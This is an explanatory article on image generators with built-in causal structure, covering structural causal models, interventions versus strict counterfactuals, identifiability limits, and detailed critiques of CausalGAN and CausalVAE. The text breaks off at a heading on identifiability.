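# Image generators with built-in causal structure, and what their counterfactual images explain

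## Causal models, image generators and what counts as an explanation

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, often together with labels such as "smiling" or "wears glasses", into a picture. Ordinary generators learn from a large collection of photographs which features tend to occur together. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also built generators with some causal structure, such as a diagram of which facial attributes cause which others, or separate components for an object's shape and its background. Users can change one factor in these generators and see the effects. The four names that come up most often are CausalGAN, CausalVAE, Counterfactual Generative Networks (CGN) and CounteRGAN, although CounteRGAN contains no causal graph.

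Developers build causal structure into image generators largely for practical reasons. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a survey by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), lists poor explainability and a tendency to absorb spurious correlations among the weaknesses of ordinary generators. In one of the survey's examples, a generator trained on brain scans can produce convincing new scans, but a doctor who wants to know how a marker affects the brain's structure has to change that marker and leave everything else alone. Developers call the altered pictures "counterfactual images" and offer them as explanations. "Counterfactual image" and "explanation" each have a strict sense and several looser ones, and many claims about these systems are true only in some of those senses.

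### How a GAN and a VAE make images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random noise into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or one from the generator, and estimates how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. If training succeeds, the generated images are statistically hard to distinguish from the photographs. The generator can then be used without the discriminator, and each new noise vector gives a new image. A conditional GAN also takes labels as input. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, write that GANs produce high-quality samples but are unstable to train, and that some collapse onto a narrow range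 of images.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, works by compression. An encoder maps an image x to a short code z, or more exactly to a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train the pair together to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, the average E runs over codes drawn from it, and KL measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises codes that stray from a simple reference distribution p(z), usually a bell curve in every dimension, so that a random draw from p(z) also decodes into a plausible image. A VAE therefore comes with a route from a picture back to a code. A plain GAN has no such route, which becomes important below.

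Neither kind of network shows which factors cause which. Both are trained to produce output that matches the distribution of the training photographs, and a distribution only records how often features occur together. For example, moustaches in photographs occur almost exclusively on men. A good generator would reproduce this pattern equally well whether being male led to moustaches, moustaches made people male, or a third factor produced both. The noise vector does not help either, since changing a single coordinate may alter the hair, the lighting and the apparent age at once.

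Photographs alone can be consistent with a very large number of causal arrangements. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers n yes-or-no features, where one feature is a coin flip and each of the others copies a single parent. Whatever the pattern of copying, an observer sees "all yes" half the time and "all no" the other half. There are n^(n−1) such patterns, so with ten features, a billion causal arrangements produce the same observations. The case is deliberately extreme, but more observations of the same kind would never distinguish the patterns. Forcing one feature at a time to "no" would distinguish them, because only that feature and the ones downstream of it would then be "no" every time.

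### Structural causal models, with a moustache

The structural causal model (SCM), developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the standard way to write down what happens when somebody forces a feature to take a particular value. An SCM has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes, called its "parents", and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. In the simplest and most common version, the noise terms are independent of one another, which assumes that no hidden factor influences two variables at once. The causal graph is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each parent to its effect and no cycles. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, the knowledge in such a graph is in its missing arrows, each of which represents the claim that one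 variable has no direct effect on another.

A toy model of face photographs needs three equations:

- G = R
- M = G × S
- I = g(G, M, T)

G is 1 if the person is male, M is 1 if there is a moustache, and I is the image, which the function g renders. There are three noise terms: R is a fair coin, S is 1 with probability 0.3, and T is everything else in the picture (bone structure, pose, lighting, background). In the second equation, M is 1 only for men with S = 1. This model oversimplifies facial hair, but it is enough to separate three operations.

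Conditioning on moustaches means selecting the photographs that have them, and these show only men. Among the photographs without moustaches, the share of men is 0.35/0.85, or about 41 per cent. A conditional GAN given only the moustache label reproduces this selection, so it generates images of men when moustaches are requested.

An intervention, written do(M = 1), instead replaces the equation for M with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. It can therefore change the effects of M but not its causes. G is still decided by a fair coin, so half of the resulting images show women with moustaches, a combination that never appeared in the training photographs. G is a cause of M, so do(G = 1) does change how many people have moustaches. Everyone is now male, and 30 per cent have one.

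Selecting cases and forcing a change can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and a drug helps those patients but harms the others. Physicians mostly prescribe the drug when they see a symptom that only resistant patients develop. The drug looks excellent because 74 per cent of the patients who took it survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But only 25 per cent would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

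A strict counterfactual concerns one particular case that has already happened. Suppose that the photograph shows a clean-shaven man, and the question is what this very photograph would have looked like had he had a moustache. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: recover the noise from what was observed. Here R = 1 and S = 0, and T takes whatever value produces this man's bones, pose and lighting.
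2. Action: intervene, in this case by replacing the equation for M with M = 1.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the recovered noise. The same man appears, in the same pose and the same light, with a moustache.

Without the first step, the model draws new noise and produces a picture of a different person. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), an intervention alters only the equations, while a counterfactual also updates the distribution of the noise based on the observed outcome.

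Abduction does not always give a single answer. For example, we might ask how a woman photographed without a moustache would have looked had she been male. Her picture holds no information about S, because when G = 0 the second equation gives M = 0 whatever S is. The correct answer is therefore a distribution of images, 30 per cent of them with a moustache, and a program that returns only one image selects one possibility without showing the other.

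Abduction is the hard step with deep networks. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, sort the options by architecture. Some networks are invertible by construction, so one can run them backwards to recover the noise. With an autoencoder, the encoder approximates it. For a GAN without an encoder, the remaining option is rejection sampling, which means drawing noise at random and keeping only the draws that reproduce the observation. This is hardly workable for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. That is why *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) says that earlier GANs containing a causal graph can produce interventions but not counterfactuals. By that standard, many pictures that their makers call counterfactual are samples from an intervention.

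Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, warn that the code a VAE's encoder produces is not the noise of an SCM. Training does not guarantee that the code is free of information about the labels, or that the decoder keeps the effects of different labels separate. If the code contains some information about the label "male", the image decoded after changing the label to "female" will keep some male features. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, add that when the reference distribution ignores the labels, several different codes may explain the data equally well, so the encoder may not find the true one even with unlimited data.

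### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Even with a perfect encoder and the ability to run any experiment, an engineer could not determine the counterfactuals, as two small models show. Let X and U be independent fair coins. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

Suppose X is whether a person wears glasses and Y is whether the person squints. In world A, glasses have no effect on whether anyone squints. In world B, they affect everyone. Half of the people squint only with glasses on, and the other half squint only with glasses off.

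| U | X | Y in A | Y in A, had X differed | Y in B | Y in B, had X differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither passive observation nor experiments can distinguish model A from model B, even though the two can imply opposite counterfactuals for the same person. In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. In A, P(Y = 1 | do(X)) is 1/2 because Y does not depend on X. In B, Y equals U under do(X = 0) and 1 − U under do(X = 1), so the probability is again 1/2 in each case. Forcing Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either model. Suppose a person wears glasses and does not squint, so X = 1 and Y = 0. In A, this means U = 0, and the person would still not squint without glasses. In B, it means U = 1, and the person would certainly squint without glasses.

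Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of the example, adapted from Pearl, in which X is a treatment and Y is survival. A randomised trial finds no effect. One patient took the treatment and died. According to one model, this patient would have died anyway, while according to the other, the treatment was fatal.

Anyone who knows the graph can tell A from B, since only B has an arrow from X to Y, but the graph does not distinguish all models that give the same experimental results. Suppose a fraction q of people follow rule B and the rest follow rule A. Every model with q above zero has the arrow and gives 1/2 in every experiment on X, but the probability that Y would have been different had X been different is q. Even with the graph fixed, q can be anything from just above 0 to 1. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of this kind for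 any two-valued cause and effect, with a single free number that no data of either sort can determine. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) states more generally that, with independent noise, the graph and the observed distribution together fix the result of every intervention. They do not fix how the outcomes with and without the intervention are related for the same draw of noise, which is what a counterfactual describes.

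This small example is not unusual. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that if one draws an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its interventional results determine all its counterfactuals is zero. Exceptions exist, such as a model in which Y simply copies X, leaving no uncertainty. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reached a related and more discouraging result: any assumption that would generally justify the step from experiments to counterfactuals cannot itself be verified statistically. The ambiguity also grows with the size of the system. Emadi builds models out of m such pairs and finds 2^m of them that agree on all interventions but disagree on counterfactuals, so twenty pairs leave about a million candidates.

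When a trained image generator shows what a face would have looked like, the choice between alternatives like A and B comes from the network's architecture or training, not from the photographs. The image is good evidence about the network's own equations, but it is evidence about the person in the photograph only as far as we trust assumptions that neither more photographs nor more experiments would confirm.

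The difficulty is much smaller when the question is about software, such as a classifier. Anyone with access can run the classifier on both the original image and the edited one and see whether the output changes, with no hidden noise to recover. The only remaining doubt is about the edit itself, for example whether an edit meant to change the moustache also changed the jaw.

### Four things an explanation can be

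So it makes a difference what one is trying to explain, and with image generators the word covers at least four jobs.

A generator can be readable by design. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), places decision trees and linear regression among the predictors whose reasoning a person can follow in the model itself. A generator with a causal graph is partly readable in this way. A user can see the arrow from "male" to "moustache" and test what it does, but an ordinary deep network still produces the pixels, and nobody can read that network. The graph explains how the generator relates its labels, and it explains real faces to the extent that it is true of them.

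When people say that a causal generator "explains a black box", they most often mean that it serves as a surrogate, an interpretable model that imitates another model's outputs. The best-known method for fitting a surrogate, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. An older method, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that imitates a whole neural network. Both methods imitate predictors. Doing the same for an image generator would require feeding it chosen inputs, recording the images, fitting a causal model to those records and reporting how closely the model tracks the generator. Training a causal generator on the same photographs as another generator involves none of these steps. It produces a second model of the photographs, and the other generator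 may handle moustaches, for example, in an entirely different way.

The most common use of counterfactual images is to test a classifier. In the definition that Kirilenko and colleagues give, a counterfactual explanation for an image x is an alternative image x′ that resembles x but gets a different verdict from the classifier f. A typical method searches for the x′ that minimises

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · cost(x, x′),

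where y is the verdict one wants to see, the cost grows with the distance between the images, and λ sets the balance between the two. A VAE or a GAN keeps the search among realistic pictures. Without that restraint the search may end in an adversarial example, a change too faint for people to see that nonetheless flips the verdict. No causal graph appears anywhere in the definition, and Kirilenko and colleagues deliberately confine themselves to non-causal methods. This is the loose sense of "counterfactual". It answers a real question, namely what would flip the verdict, but often several different edits would do so. A causal model can add discipline about which features ought to change along with the one that the user edits.

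The remaining task is to intervene on the parts of an existing generator. Moraffah and colleagues describe work by Bau and others that looks for internal units whose active regions coincide with a class of object in the image, then sets the values of those units to measure their effect on whether such objects appear. Besserve and others asked whether a face generator has an internal encoding of the eyes that one can manipulate independently of the other features. Here the causal graph is the wiring of the network, so it is known and the interventions are exact, but it is still hard to say what a unit means.

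Each of the four jobs needs different evidence. A readable generator needs a defensible causal graph, and a surrogate needs a measure of how closely it matches the model it imitates. Testing a classifier requires edits that make the intended changes, while studying the inside of a generator requires forcing changes there that have visible effects. A fair assessment of CausalGAN, CausalVAE, CGN, CounteRGAN and their successors depends on which of these jobs each one does, regardless of its title.

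### Scores for realism and for correctness

Two automatic scores for realism recur throughout the literature. The Inception Score (IS) rises when an image classifier called Inception confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the whole batch spreads over many classes. It doesn't use real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), as *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes it, compares the distributions of high-level features that an Inception network extracts from real and generated images. A higher IS or a lower FID is better.

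Other scores test the counterfactual itself. To measure composition, researchers request a change that should leave the image as it is, such as giving a moustached man the moustache he already has, and measure how far the output differs from the original. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat this empty change several times, which makes the particular ways a model distorts images easier to see. Effectiveness measures whether the requested change has appeared. A hand-written program can check this if the attribute is simple enough to compute from the pixels. For something like a moustache, researchers usually train a separate network, which may have learned shortcuts of its own.

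A counterfactual image is minimal if nothing changed beyond what the intervention required. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) measures minimality with a score called CLD, where lower is better.

Composition and effectiveness hold in every SCM, so a system that fails either test is not computing the counterfactuals of any causal model. Passing is weaker evidence. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) observes, a program that always returns its input unchanged gets a perfect composition score. Models A and B both pass the two tests without error, yet they give contradictory answers about the person with the glasses.

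## CausalGAN and the causal graph over face labels

The moustache example comes from *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), which describes a face generator with a causal graph over its labels. The paper aims to fix a weakness in the conditional GANs of the time, which drew each label independently of the others. If such a network generates birds from a colour label and a species label, a user who asks for blue birds gets blue eagles as well as blue jays, because the colour doesn't affect the choice of species. With faces, setting the label "female" leaves moustaches as common as before, although it should remove most of them. Independent labels amount to a causal graph with no arrows, which CausalGAN replaces with a graph that its makers drew by hand.

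### Wiring a generator to match a graph

Take the graph X → Z ← Y, in which X and Y both cause Z. An engineer can build it from three small networks. The first turns some noise into X, the second turns separate noise into Y, and the third takes X, Y and a further helping of noise and computes Z. Kocaoglu and colleagues call a generator "consistent" with a graph if every output has this form:

output i = fᵢ(outputs for the parents of i, noise block i)

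Here fᵢ is a set of network layers, and no two outputs share a noise block. An ordinary generator is not consistent because one noise vector feeds all its outputs and acts like a hidden common cause. In a consistent generator, a user can intervene by replacing one output with a constant.

A generator is a "causal implicit generative model" if it is consistent with the causal graph and its outputs have the same joint distribution as the data. ("Implicit" means that it can draw samples but can't compute how probable a sample is.) Wiring the generator according to the graph meets the first condition, and GAN training meets the second. The generator can then simulate interventions without further training, because the graph and the observed distribution together determine their effects.

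They come without extra work only under strong assumptions. Someone has to supply the true graph, and no hidden factor may influence two of the variables. Kocaoglu's lecture slides on the same work, *CausalGAN* (2019), add strict positivity, which means that every combination of values must have some chance of occurring in the data. Face photographs violate this condition, as the moustache example below shows.

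### First stage: the Causal Controller

One network could produce the labels and the picture together, with the picture as the last variable in the graph. Kocaoglu and colleagues tried this, passing the labels to the discriminator as an extra image channel. After 20,000 training steps, the network had not learned to generate faces. They suspect that the discriminator focused on the labels and gave the generator no useful signal about the picture. So they split the work into two stages, generating the labels first and then the picture. This split is valid as long as the labels cause the picture and the picture causes none of the labels.

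The first stage, a network called the Causal Controller, produces labels in the order of the graph. Each label has its own six-layer network, which takes the values of the label's parents and some uniform noise. Labels are either 0 or 1, and standard GAN training works poorly with discrete outputs. The Controller is therefore a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that measures how far probability would have to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. After training, 96 per cent of its outputs lay within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and the researchers rounded them before passing them to the next stage.

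The Controller was trained on nine labels from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. In its graph, "male" has arrows to "moustache", "bald" and "wearing lipstick", while "smiling" has arrows to "mouth slightly open" and "narrow eyes". No arrow connects "male" and "young". The Controller reproduced the frequency of single labels well. It produced "moustache" 4.6 per cent of the time, against 4.2 per cent in the data. Its largest error was for "male", at 38.4 per cent against 41.7.

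### Second stage: three networks that judge the picture

The image generator produces a face from random noise and labels supplied by the trained Controller. Three other networks evaluate the result. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The Labeler learns to predict labels from real photographs, and the generator's loss falls when the Labeler predicts the requested labels from a generated image. The Anti-Labeler learns the same task only from generated images, and the generator's loss rises when the Anti-Labeler succeeds.

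Penalising the generator for pictures with readable labels helps prevent a failure that Kocaoglu and colleagues call label-conditioned mode collapse. A generator can satisfy the Labeler by drawing the same face with glasses every time somebody asks for glasses. An Anti-Labeler trained on that output would quickly learn to recognise the face and infer the label, so the penalty discourages repetition.

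The mathematics gives a fuller account. Take a single label l that equals 1 with probability ρ. Write p for the distribution of real images and q for that of generated ones, with p₁ and q₁ for the images labelled 1 and p₀ and q₀ for the rest. When all three judges are as good as they can be:

- the discriminator contributes KL(p ‖ (p + q)/2), as in any GAN, plus an extra term KL(q ‖ p);
- the Labeler and the Anti-Labeler together contribute the average, over generated images, of KL(q(l | x) ‖ p(l | x)), which measures how far the generated link between picture and label differs from the real one.

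The extra term covers the pictures and the second item covers the labels given the pictures. By the chain rule for KL, the two add up to a comparison within each label, and the generator's loss becomes

−1 + KL(p ‖ (p + q)/2) + (1 − ρ) · KL(q₀ ‖ p₀) + ρ · KL(q₁ ‖ p₁).

A KL term is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the loss reaches its minimum of −1 only if q₀ = p₀ and q₁ = p₁. This means that, given a label, the best possible generator draws images from the same distribution as real photographs with that label, which is the paper's main theorem. Without the Anti-Labeler, the loss no longer reduces to this sum of KL terms, and the guarantee is lost.

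Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, analysed the same defect in AC-GAN, an earlier design that trains its generator with a label classifier but has nothing like the Anti-Labeler. They proved that even if the generated images match the data overall, training with the classifier pushes the generator to produce each image only under its most likely label. In one test, they made two groups of handwritten digits, one half zeros and half ones, the other half zeros and half twos. A zero could belong to either group, and AC-GAN generated fewer zeros as the weight on the classifier rose. Adding a second classifier, trained only on generated images, restored the zeros. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, it raised the Inception Score from 5.37 to 9.34 and cut the FID from 82.45 to 7.22. Their system has no causal graph, so an Anti-Labeler is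 apparently useful in any generator with labels, and any improvement it makes to CausalGAN's image quality does not come from the causal structure.

The version of CausalGAN that generated the published faces also departs from the theorem in several ways. With d labels, the proof requires a Labeler with 2^d outputs, one per combination, or 512 for nine labels. The implemented Labeler has nine outputs, one per label. Kocaoglu and colleagues show that this is enough if the image fully determines all its labels, and they argue that CelebA meets this condition. That seems reasonable for eyeglasses but less so for "young" or "narrow eyes", since two people could easily disagree about the same photograph. Kocaoglu and colleagues also swapped the order of the terms in the label losses because this produced sharper images.

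The largest departure from the theory concerns the Anti-Labeler. As the generated faces become realistic, the Anti-Labeler comes to resemble the Labeler, so the generator is trained to reduce one network's error while increasing the error of a nearly identical one. Kocaoglu and colleagues found that the images then began to reflect the labels less. They therefore multiplied the Anti-Labeler's term by e^(−t/T), where t counts training iterations and T is 3,000, roughly one pass through the data. The weight drops to 0.37 after one pass and to less than 0.01 after five, so the term on which the proof depends is nearly absent for most of a long training run. The theorem is good evidence that the design makes sense, but its guarantee doesn't cover the generator the researchers trained.

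### Women with moustaches

If the Controller is a causal implicit generative model for the labels, and the image generator generates images correctly for every combination of labels, then together they form a causal implicit generative model for the labels and the image, which can sample from interventions. Its causal graph is the label graph plus an arrow from every label to the image. This result assumes that every combination of labels has nonzero probability.

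In CelebA, about 42 per cent of the faces are male and essentially all the moustaches belong to men. Selecting generated faces with moustaches therefore gives P(Male = 1 | Mustache = 1) ≈ 1. As in the toy model, forcing the moustache label to 1 leaves everybody's sex as it was, so

P(Male = 1 | do(Mustache = 1)) = P(Male = 1) = 0.42.

The published samples are consistent with this. The row of faces selected for moustaches shows only men, while the row made by intervention shows both men and women with moustaches. Intervening to make faces bald also produces both sexes. Selecting for lipstick gives only women, while intervening gives both sexes. However, the figure of 0.42 is calculated from the graph and the data, not from a count of generated faces. The Controller trained on this graph produces 38 per cent men, so its figure would be nearer 0.38.

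The sample images show little when the labels are more weakly related. In CelebA, 48 per cent of all faces are smiling, compared with 76 per cent of those with slightly open mouths and 59 per cent of those with narrow eyes. Selecting faces with either feature should therefore raise the share of smiles, but imposing the feature by intervention should not. Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge that ten sample images may be too few to show this difference.

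The women with moustaches are the system's most striking output, but the theorem does not cover them. CelebA contains no such combination and the Controller never produces it in training, so the image generator never receives it, and the loss does not depend on what the generator would produce for it. The theorem would hold whether the result was a woman with a moustache, a man with a moustache or a grey smear. Yet under do(Mustache = 1), about 58 per cent of the labels given to the generator have this combination.

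Kocaoglu and colleagues report that the generator extrapolates to women with moustaches "when the CausalGAN model is not trained for very long". Presumably the network first learns to draw moustaches and female faces by partly separate means, and the two happen to combine. Nothing in longer training keeps them separate. The result therefore depends on when the engineers stop training, which is an odd basis for a causal claim.

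In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) take a more favourable view of CausalGAN. They compare it with two face editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN, whose adversarial training penalises unrealistic images and so discourages rare combinations of attributes. They argue that CausalGAN is prepared to generate a woman with a moustache because its causal graph allows the intervention. But CausalGAN also has a discriminator, and its generator isn't trained on that combination either. The graph makes it possible to request such a face, but it doesn't help the network generate one.

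### The same fit with every arrow reversed

The discussion so far has taken the causal graph as given, but Kocaoglu and colleagues also tested what happens when the graph changes.

The CausalGAN paper measured fit by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With the hand-drawn graph, the distance between the Controller's labels and the real ones levelled off at about 0.14, because the graph leaves out relationships that exist in the data and training cannot restore them. Completing the graph, by putting the nine labels in order and drawing an arrow from each label to every later one (36 arrows in total), reduced the distance to about 0. Reversing all 36 arrows, so that lipstick and smiles became causes of a person's sex, also gave a distance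 of about 0.

Two labels are enough to see why. In the data, 58 per cent of faces are women without moustaches, 38 per cent are men without and 4 per cent are men with. A model can draw the sex first and then the moustache, or the moustache first and then the sex, and either order reproduces these three figures exactly. The interventions are a different story:

| Result | Male → Moustache | Moustache → Male |
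|---|---|---|
| Men, no intervention | 42% | 42% |
| Men under do(Moustache = 1) | 42% | 100% |
| Moustaches under do(Male = 1) | about 10% | 4% |
| Moustaches under do(Male = 0) | 0% | 4% |

The model on the right is absurd, but recognising this takes prior knowledge about moustaches, because both models can fit the data equally well. Nine labels can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and a complete graph built on any of these rankings can match the data perfectly. Kocaoglu makes this point in his slides: "Correctness of causal direction does not affect how well NNs can fit."

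The graph that fits the data better can even be the less credible one. Much of what the hand-drawn graph misses is the link between age and sex. About two thirds of the CelebA faces not labelled young are men, compared with about a third of those labelled young. The hand-drawn graph misses this difference because it treats the two labels as independent. The completed graph captures it with an arrow from "young" to "male". Read causally, that arrow means that making people older would turn many of them into men, with 68 per cent male under do(Young = 0) and 35 per cent under do(Young = 1). A more likely explanation is that men keep appearing in film and television to a later age than women. That would affect who ends up in the collection, which a graph over these nine labels cannot represent.

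Data can help somewhat in choosing a graph. In a smaller experiment, Kocaoglu and colleagues generated three variables from known graphs, using random cubic polynomials, and averaged 20 runs for each model. When the data came from the chain X → Y → Z, a generator wired as a chain converged best. One wired as X → Y ← Z did worse because that wiring makes X and Z independent, and in the data they are dependent. When the data came from a graph linking every pair of variables, neither of these sparser wirings converged. A poor fit can therefore reveal a missing arrow, and in some graphs the pattern of independence also determines an arrow's direction. But on two of the three datasets, a plain three-layer network with no causal structure fitted best, so comparing how well generators fit the data would be an unreliable way to pick a graph.

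CausalGAN doesn't attempt to pick one. Its makers state that they assume the graph, and that with wrong arrows the conditional samples will still be right while the interventional ones will differ. A user who learns from CausalGAN that sex affects moustaches, and not the reverse, has learned what Kocaoglu and colleagues drew. The numbers attached to the arrows do come from the data, such as the 10 per cent of men with moustaches. (CausalVAE, a later system, tries to learn the arrows as well.)

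Later work has addressed the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. *CausalGAN* acknowledges that such causes may exist even for sex and moustaches, but ignores them. *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference* (2024) introduces an adversarial training method that allows for them and can use pre-trained image generators. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (2024) samples from interventions using conditional generators, including diffusion models, and also lists CausalGAN among the methods that cannot handle hidden variables in the graph. Both approaches still need someone to supply the graph.

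### How good the faces look

Kocaoglu and colleagues built the image stage on two existing designs. CausalGAN extends DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015. CausalBEGAN extends BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder that scores images by how accurately it rebuilds them. CausalBEGAN has a Labeler but no Anti-Labeler, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

After Kocaoglu and colleagues added labels to BEGAN, the images that scored best with the Labeler were sometimes noisy or misshapen, because the label loss doesn't require faces to look realistic. BEGAN adjusts its training according to a margin, a running comparison of how well the discriminator rebuilds real and generated images. The researchers added a second margin for the labels and a third that compares the first two, so that training emphasizes the labels mainly when image quality is already good. Without the third margin, quality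 fell most for rare labels. For example, faces generated under do(Mustache = 1) looked much worse than those generated under do(Mustache = 0). Even the full version failed to capture the eyeglasses label properly when the researchers varied it on its own. Only about 6 per cent of the faces in CelebA wear glasses.

The paper presents these results as pictures, including 256 random samples from each model as a check on variety. It reports no Inception Score or FID, and doesn't compare either model with a plain DCGAN or BEGAN trained on the same photographs, so we don't know how much the causal structure reduces realism in this system. There is some reason to expect the graph itself to have little effect on realism, because it sits entirely in the Controller. The network that produces the pixels is an ordinary conditional generator. The damage the researchers describe came from the label losses,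 and a generator without a causal graph could also use those losses.

### No way in for a given photograph

CausalGAN has no encoder, so it cannot edit a given photograph. Parafita and Vitrià considered using it for this but rejected it because the result could look nothing like the original. A survey by Komanduri and colleagues lists its counterfactual inference as "heuristic" and its main feature as sampling from interventions.

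Abduction is unnecessary for faces that CausalGAN generated itself, because the engineer already has the noise that produced them and can reuse it with a different label. Kocaoglu and colleagues come close to this when they slide one label from 0 to 1 and hold the noise fixed, but they also hold all the other labels fixed, so the change doesn't affect labels downstream in the graph. Sliding "male" to 1 in this way would leave the lipstick on. A strict counterfactual would require rerunning the Controller with its original noise and letting the lipstick label change in response.

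Parafita and Vitrià suggested adding an encoder, as ImageCFGen later did, but doubted that it would work well because they had got poor results from Fader Networks and AttGAN, which have similar designs. They instead kept the Causal Controller, modified it to compute probabilities as well, and used it to examine a classifier. To avoid needing an image generator, they used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that covers every combination of six factors, such as floor colour and object shape. They could then look up the scene that matched the altered graph's output.

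Their test case was a scene that the classifier had misclassified. They set each factor to each of its possible values in turn, each time drawing 100 sets of factors from the altered graph and recording the classifier's score on the matching scenes. They drew new noise for the factors downstream of the change instead of recovering the original noise, so each result is an average over possible scenes rather than a strict counterfactual. Only changing the floor's hue corrected the classification. The hue had been between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier would have classified the scene correctly with a hue between 0.6 and 0.9.

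## CausalVAE and the causal layer inside an autoencoder

CausalGAN cannot start from a given photograph, and it needs a causal graph drawn by hand. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tried to remove both limits by placing a small structural causal model between the encoder and decoder of a VAE. The encoder maps an image back to the noise, and the arrows of the causal model are numbers learned along with the rest of the network.

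CausalVAE's running example is a simple drawing of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The light's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and length. Earlier VAEs were mostly built to find factors that vary independently, so they don't suit a picture where two factors depend on the other two.

### From the image to the noise and back

An image x passes through four stages:

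1. The encoder turns x into a noise vector ε with one entry per concept (pendulum angle, light position, shadow position, shadow length). In the paper's equations it also receives the concept labels u.
2. The causal layer turns the noise into factors, z = Aᵀz + ε, or equivalently z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε. The entry A_ji is the strength of the arrow from factor j to factor i, and zero means no arrow.
3. The mask layer recomputes each factor from its parents, z_i = g_i(A_i ∘ z) + ε_i. Here A_i holds the weights of the arrows into factor i, ∘ multiplies entry by entry so that everything except the parents becomes zero, and g_i is a mildly nonlinear function.
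4. The decoder draws an image from the recomputed factors.

The causal layer computes all the factors in one step. The mask layer has a separate equation for each factor, so a user can override one factor. The arithmetic is the same when each factor is a short vector, as in the experiments (4 numbers for the synthetic pictures, 32 for faces).

Take two factors, an arrow of weight 0.8 from z₁ to z₂, and g equal to the identity. If the encoder returns ε = (1, 0.5), then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.3. Setting z₁ to 0 gives z₂ = 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Setting z₂ to 0 leaves z₁ at 1, because z₂ doesn't appear in the equation for z₁.

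In both cases the noise stays at the values recovered from this image, so the procedure has the form of a strict counterfactual: abduction by the encoder, then action, then prediction. The answer still depends on the form of the equations. Because they only add the noise, lowering z₁ by 1 lowers z₂ by exactly 0.8 in every image. The data don't show that everyone responds equally, just as they couldn't distinguish between the two models of glasses and squinting.

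As Yang and colleagues describe it, a single pass through the mask layer carries a change only to a factor's direct children. If we add a third factor with z₃ = z₂, setting z₁ to 0 changes z₂ to 0.5, but the same pass computes z₃ from the old value of z₂ and leaves it at 1.3. To correct z₃, the program has to run the layer again or update the factors one by one in causal order.

### The loss and the acyclicity penalty

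Training maximises the usual VAE objective with one extra term:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(ε | x, u) ‖ p(ε)) − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u)).

The first two terms are the usual VAE terms, with the noise ε as the code. The third pulls each factor z_i towards a bell curve centred on its label u_i. This gives each factor its meaning. For example, it makes the factor for shadow length follow the labelled length.

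Yang and colleagues then add three penalties. One is the average of ‖u − σ(Aᵀu)‖², where σ is a logistic function, and it is small when each label is predictable from the labels of its parents. Another applies the same idea to the factors, as the average of Σ‖z_i − g_i(A_i ∘ z)‖². The last one keeps the graph free of cycles:

H(A) = tr((I + cA ∘ A)ⁿ) − n,

where n is the number of factors, c is a positive constant and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With two factors, a weight a in one direction and b in the other, this works out as 2c²a²b², which is zero only if at least one of the two arrows is missing. With more factors, the trace adds similar products for every loop in the graph. The penalty is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it, and there is no need to search through graphs one at a time.

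### What the identifiability theorem promises

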